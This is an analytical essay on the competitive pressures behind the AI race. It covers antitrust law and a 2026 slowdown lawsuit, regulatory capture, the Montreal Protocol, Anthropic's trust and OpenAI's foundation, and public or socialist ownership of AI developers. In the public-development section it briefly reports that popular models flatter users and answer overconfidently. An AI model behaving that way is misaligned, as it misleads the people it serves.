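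Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Companies are, however, allowed to jointly ask the government to restrict them all, as the Staffordshire potters asked Parliament to do.

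Antitrust law is also unclear about some cooperation between competitors. In December 2024 the US government withdrew its 2000 guidelines on such cooperation, and in February 2026 it asked for advice on replacing them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics notes suggestions that antitrust worries may limit joint work on unreleased models, where the danger is greater. An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress protect safety research as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks.

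In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI after the companies' leaders publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone but object to "collective restraint", which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes Amodei's statement that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

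AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

An exemption would make an agreement legal, but it would not force companies to keep it. One of Miller's readers pointed out that if most companies slow down, the one that cheats gains more. The Blackburn mill owners' agreement also shows that the strongest members may use a slowdown to expand at the expense of the rest.

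An antitrust exemption could let companies enforce a safety agreement as well as discuss one. Courts won't enforce an illegal cartel's agreement, so its members can't sue one that cheats. If Congress made a safety agreement legal, the companies could sign a binding contract, each deposit more money than it could gain by cheating, and let independent inspectors decide who forfeits a deposit. Congress could limit the exemption to specified dangers and forbid any discussion of prices. The contract would still not bind a company that refused to sign, or one in another country.

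### Governments race too

If one government imposes strict rules, companies may move somewhere with weaker ones, and governments may loosen their rules to attract them. American states earn fees from the companies that register there, and a company can register in one state while doing business in all of them. New Jersey attracted many of the largest companies in the 1890s by loosening its company law. When it tightened the law again in 1913, companies went to Delaware. In 1933 the American judge Louis Brandeis described this competition between states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974 the law professor William Cary complained that Delaware was leading a race for the bottom.

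The evidence on Delaware is less clear than Cary thought. His critics replied that investors pay less for shares in a company whose state lets managers cheat shareholders, so states have a reason to write good law. Robert Daines found in 2001 that companies registered in Delaware were worth about 5 per cent more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage had disappeared after 1996. The pressure Cary described still exists. In 2025, after Tesla moved its registration to Texas, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals that benefit a company's controlling owner.

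The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite process, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wouldn't give up such a large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level.

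How easily companies can escape a law depends largely on what it applies to. A company can leave Delaware's corporate law by reincorporating in Texas without losing customers, but a carmaker can't avoid California's emissions rules by building the cars it sells there in Ohio. Rules on what companies may sell therefore tend to spread from large markets, while rules on where or how they work are easier to escape. Shareholders can at least protect themselves against weak corporate law by paying less for shares, but people whom an AI disaster might harm have no comparable way to protect themselves.

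Laws on sales can reach only some AI development. Europe can require tests for any model that companies sell there, and few developers would want to lose European customers. But a company can train a model in another country and use it only for its own research, which a law on sales wouldn't cover. Companies can also keep models out of Europe, as Meta did with some new ones in 2024, blaming uncertain regulation.

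Governments have also shown signs of racing on AI. Choi and colleagues note that the US government has prioritized removing "red tape" and that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. A federal law that overrode state laws would prevent a California effect within the United States. Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further, which a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) requested in a letter to the Senate in September.

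### Firms that write their own rules

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. The companies know the technology best, care most about the rules, and can offer officials well-paid jobs. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* relays an investigation by TechTimes into an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. TechTimes found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were helping to decide which models the government would examine before release. The companies might set the threshold for examination so high that their own models are exempt, or design tests that smaller rivals can't afford.

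American aviation has suffered from both kinds of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes from 1938 to 1978, and in that time it let no new airline join the major carriers.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation safety, grew too close to Boeing. It let the company's own employees carry out much of the approval of the 737 MAX, which Boeing was hurrying to sell against a new Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulatory capture had left Boeing to do much of the checking itself while competition gave it a reason to hurry.

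This is a strong argument against letting companies test themselves, but a weaker one against regulation. Flying became far safer over decades under the same regulator, and governments grounded the aircraft worldwide after the second crash. The coalition's letter asks for independent audits and government standards. Keeping companies liable even when they follow the rules would also help, because a company that had weakened a rule would still pay for the harm.

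A rule that keeps out small competitors does not always reduce safety, since in some models of the AI race, firms take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. But a legislature should decide openly whether to exclude small competitors, rather than let established companies exclude them through a technical threshold.

### What made the Montreal Protocol hold

The Montreal Protocol has overcome most of the obstacles on Miller's list. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The harm was global and would take decades to appear, and the industry disputed it. Governments still signed the protocol in 1987, promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet confirmed the cause of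 the hole they had found in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

Cutting CFCs was the United States' best choice whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion.

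Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty changed their incentives. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and later stopped selling to them. As more countries joined, those that refused lost more. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do it. The treaty took effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it, so none of them had to go first. These terms moved reluctant countries from the prisoner's dilemma towards the trust game.

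Companies accepted limits on CFCs when they saw a profit in doing so. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years but supported an international agreement from 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and a worldwide limit would stop competitors from undercutting them with cheap CFCs. DuPont's support helped the treaty succeed.

Scientists could also detect cheating without permission to inspect factories, because they could measure the banned gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

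An AI agreement would share one advantage with the ozone treaty, since a few companies do most of the work of building advanced AI. In other ways it would be harder. If one country alone stopped building dangerous AI, it would still be exposed to everyone else's, whereas the United States could have gained more than a third of the ozone treaty's benefits by acting alone. Refrigerators work almost as well with other gases, but no substitute gives a company or an army the advantage of having the most capable AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors can't tell from outside what a company is training in them.

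Restrictions on selling the most advanced computer chips might take the place of the treaty's trade rules, because very few companies can make these chips. The United States already restricts their sale to China, but mainly to stay ahead. For the restrictions to work as the trade rules did for CFCs, the United States would have to accept the same limits on dangerous AI as China, and sell China the chips once it joined the agreement.

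## Whether different ownership can remove the pressure

Laws, taxes and treaties change what AI companies gain by racing but leave them in private hands. Another approach is to change who owns or controls a developer, so that the people in charge want something other than profit. But investors are only one source of pressure. Whoever owns the developer, customers can leave for a better product, lenders can stop lending, and a rival can build the dangerous system first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to protect their missions from investor pressure.

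### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This allows directors to give up profit for safety but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public whom an accident might harm cannot.

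Since the flotation in November 2026, two special shares have decided who controls the board. Neither carries any right to profits.

| | Founders' share | Trust's share |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it elects | Three of seven | Four of seven |
| Other powers | 50.1 per cent of general shareholder votes | Advice to the company |
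| Outside its control | The trust's four directors | Daily management and strategy |
| When it ends | After fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days | No expiry date |

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to enrich beneficiaries. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The four in office in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trustees look like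 a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

The founders' share protects the company from its other shareholders. Public investors could all vote to dismiss the founders' directors or speed up development and still lose. But if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes, so the protection is weakest when the founders are divided. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms once the share expires, which will make a sudden takeover harder.

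The trust is harder to remove, but removing it is not impossible. When Anthropic created the trust, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such override in the company charter that applied just before the flotation, and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees have a special class of share for this kind of limited vote. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while the employees support it.

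The trust also has no direct power to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors who ignore a danger, but a company can release a model in a day, possibly before they act. Before the flotation, Anthropic had to warn the trust of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says he has seen nothing in the prospectus requiring executives to let the board decide on a risky release.

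Even the trust's majority on the board depends on filling its seats. In early October it had appointed only three of its four directors, so the board was split evenly between directors chosen by the trust and directors chosen by others. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

### OpenAI's changing structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The cap was meant for a future in which AGI produced enormous wealth. Until returns reached the cap, investors had the same reason to want profit as in any other company.

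The non-profit's board kept full legal control of OpenAI and used it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and investors had no vote. But Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Many of them were also expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The episode suggests that the board's legal control was limited in practice. It is a poor test of whether the board would have stopped a dangerous model, because an independent review confirmed that the board had acted out of distrust, not concern about safety.

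In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, which gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust has.

The foundation can also stop a model more directly. Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an agreement with California's attorney general. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

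These powers are stronger on paper than Anthropic's, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces this problem. The foundation also becomes poorer when the company's value falls, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake. Unless executives wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and the committee stopped them, OpenAI's cancellation of the model does not show that the committee works.

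### Pressures that remain

Shareholders without effective votes can still sell their shares. In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever owned, decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever could not easily remove the board, and Fortune reports that American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. A falling share price would matter to Anthropic when it wanted to sell more shares or use them to attract staff.

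Lenders and suppliers have contracts that no arrangement of votes can cancel. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes companies that fill several roles. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in the flotation. Google and Amazon each own more than 13 per cent of Anthropic, in shares without ordinary votes. Their contracts and those of other suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on promised funds and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner stresses that this does not show any supplier has used its rights to put pressure on the company.

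Some of the terms nevertheless reward haste. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Interest on the Broadcom loans is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Anthropic can afford to delay a model by six weeks, as it did in November, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years unless its existing products kept bringing in more money or its suppliers agreed to new terms. It had promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the flotation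 at $131 billion, and it expected to keep another $117 billion from selling shares. Together, the cash and share proceeds would cover the year's commitments three times over, but only a little more than a quarter of the $900 billion.

Rivals are a separate source of pressure. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. Founders who control 50.1 per cent of the votes can ignore a shareholder who demands recursive self-improvement, but they can't stop OpenAI from achieving it.

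Even a developer with no interest in money may race. Suppose a non-profit laboratory thinks its own system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 15 per cent chance. If it gives up, it expects the rival to build the system, so it puts the risk at 15 per cent. If it competes, it expects to win half the time, but haste will add two percentage points to the danger of each system. The average of 7 and 17 per cent is 12, so competing seems safer. Now suppose the rival is also a non-profit and thinks its own system is the safer one, by the same margin, so both compete. If each system would really have had a 10 per cent risk without the haste, competing has raised the danger from 10 to 12 per cent, even though both laboratories meant to reduce it.

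Giving AI a better purpose removes one reason to race, but it doesn't give a developer any reason to trust a competitor. This is a problem for Nick Couldry's diagnosis that the trouble lies in the economic purposes AI serves.

### Public development

Schneier and Sanders want structural reform of the economic and political systems that shape AI. In their example, an AI assistant saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend longer with each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The software is the same either way, and the medical practice's incentives decide how it is used. They argue that incentives also affect which technical problems developers work on. Developers have worked hard to make models use the web and email, but popular models still flatter people and answer too confidently, which Schneier and Sanders blame on a wish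 to please users.

Their best example of another way to build AI is Apertus, a model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers trained it on an existing public supercomputer run on hydroelectric power, using data they had checked for permission. They did not need to earn a return for investors.

The Apertus technical report estimated that training the larger of the model's two versions would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Renting those chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost around $18 million. This excludes salaries, failed experiments and most of the cost of preparing the data, but it is far less than the $70.7 billion of commitments that Anthropic had to meet in a year. Those commitments also pay for running models for customers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

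Apertus was also a much smaller effort than the leading commercial models. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Apertus. That is less than a third of what the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. Apertus did well on multilingual tests compared with other models that anyone can download, but it was never at the frontier.

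An earlier public project had the same strengths and limits. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, a model they had trained on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. It was as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 and covered 46 human languages, but OpenAI had announced GPT-3 two years earlier.

These projects show that people can build useful AI without investors, and that a city or hospital need not depend on a few American companies for every task. They don't show how a public developer would behave in the race, because neither project was in it. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* links Switzerland's efforts to a model in which a cautious public project can slow private rivals. But a project with no realistic chance of winning gives those rivals little reason to slow. A government would have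 to spend tens of billions of dollars on a serious contender, and voters or ministers would probably expect victories in return.

### Social ownership

Socialists usually want more than the addition of a public laboratory alongside private ones. Wittekindt's complaint that monopolies have appropriated humanity's collective labour implies that society as a whole should own AI. Common ownership doesn't settle who would make the decisions, and socialist economists have given different answers.

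In *After Capitalism* (2002), the American philosopher David Schweickart proposed an economy in which workers elect their managers and firms still compete in markets. Firms pay a tax to use buildings and machines that society owns. The government shares the revenue among regions, where public banks lend it out. Elected bodies would therefore influence how much money goes to AI, instead of private investors.

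Schweickart argues that worker-run firms have less reason to expand. Suppose a firm of 100 workers has $10 million to share, or $100,000 each. If it doubles in size, 200 workers share $20 million and each still gets $100,000, whereas a private owner's profit would double. This is a direct answer to Karl Marx's claim that competition compels firms to accumulate, but it applies better to a bakery than to an AI developer, which can sell its model to many more customers without hiring in proportion. If the 100 workers doubled their sales without hiring, each would receive $200,000. The conduct of OpenAI's staff in 2023 also suggests that workers with a stake in a fast-growing developer won't necessarily side with a cautious board.

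The British economist Pat Devine went further in *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988). Firms would still sell their products, but a body for each industry would decide their investment by negotiation among representatives of workers, customers, the public and others affected by its decisions. For AI, such a body could decide how many data centres to build and when to train a larger model. This would solve the collective action problem among the firms it covered, because none could gain by investing more than the others. Negotiation might be slow, though that matters less if the aim is to slow a dangerous race, and some representatives would know far less than the developers.

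John Roemer, an American economist, gave the best argument that equal ownership would reduce harm to outsiders. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), he pointed out that people with large shareholdings gain from profitable pollution and lobby to allow it. Suppose a risky AI product would earn $10 billion and do $25 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over 250 million adults, or $100 each. If those adults owned the company equally, each would gain only $40 from the profit and would want to stop the product. Someone who owned 1 per cent would gain $100 million and want to release it.

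Social ownership gives a country's citizens a better reason to protect one another than to protect foreigners. In the same example, if four-fifths of the damage fell abroad, each adult at home would lose only $20 and still gain $40. Equal owners who thought only of themselves would then vote for the product.

Socialist plans are weakest in dealing with competition between countries. Schweickart would tax imports from countries that compete through low wages or lax environmental rules, which would protect the worker-run firms in his plan but do nothing about a foreign AI that threatens national security. Revolutionary socialists such as Wittekindt's organisation want to end capitalism everywhere. Until they succeed, the first country to adopt their system would face capitalist rivals, and the Soviet record gives little reason to think it would stay out of an AI race.

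### A state developer without an outside regulator

A state that owns the developer may want military power or prestige as badly as a company wants profit. It also has to regulate itself. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared publicly and privately owned facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. A fine on a public utility comes out of a town's budget, and the town's politicians can complain to the politicians who oversee the regulator.

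From the late 1990s, American utilities whose prices the government set sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that earned more when the reactors ran more. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety improved after the sales. An unsafe reactor often has to shut down, which costs its owner money, and the same federal regulator oversaw both kinds of owner. Most of the utilities were also private, so the sales did not test public ownership. They show that a stronger profit motive need not make a dangerous technology less safe if there is an independent regulator.

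The best reply is that a state can separate the regulator from the operator. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new body. A democracy could likewise put a public AI developer under an agency with its own budget, staff protected from dismissal, and the power to stop a training run. Courts and a free press, which the Soviet Union lacked, would help keep that agency independent. This makes the objection less serious in some countries, but it helps little if the leading rival is a dictatorship.

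Public ownership may also make it easier to carry out an agreement between countries. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They eliminated 2,692 missiles in less than four years. Both governments owned the missiles, so neither had to overcome a company's lawsuit or compensate its shareholders. But public ownership isn't essential to such agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, because governments passed laws requiring owners to admit them.

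### Which pressure each option removes

The table separates the demand for profit from the need to survive in the market, because a company with patient owners can still lose its customers.

| Option | Owners' demand for profit | Survival in the market | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with a trust, foundation or controlling founders | Weaker | Remains | Remains |
| A public developer beside private ones | Gone for that developer only | Gone for that developer while the state pays | Remains |
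| Worker-run firms that compete | Workers' wish for higher incomes takes its place | Remains | Remains |
| Social ownership with jointly planned investment | Much weaker | Gone within the country | Remains |
| A single state developer | Much weaker | Gone within the country | Remains, and may grow |

A single state developer and jointly planned investment reduce domestic competition the most, but both depend on a government that wants caution. If ministers see AI as a weapon, replacing several companies with one national project could speed up the race, because the state could direct all the country's computing power and best researchers to one goal. Rivalry between states would weaken only if governments could check that others were also holding back, and they could arrange inspections whether developers were private or public.
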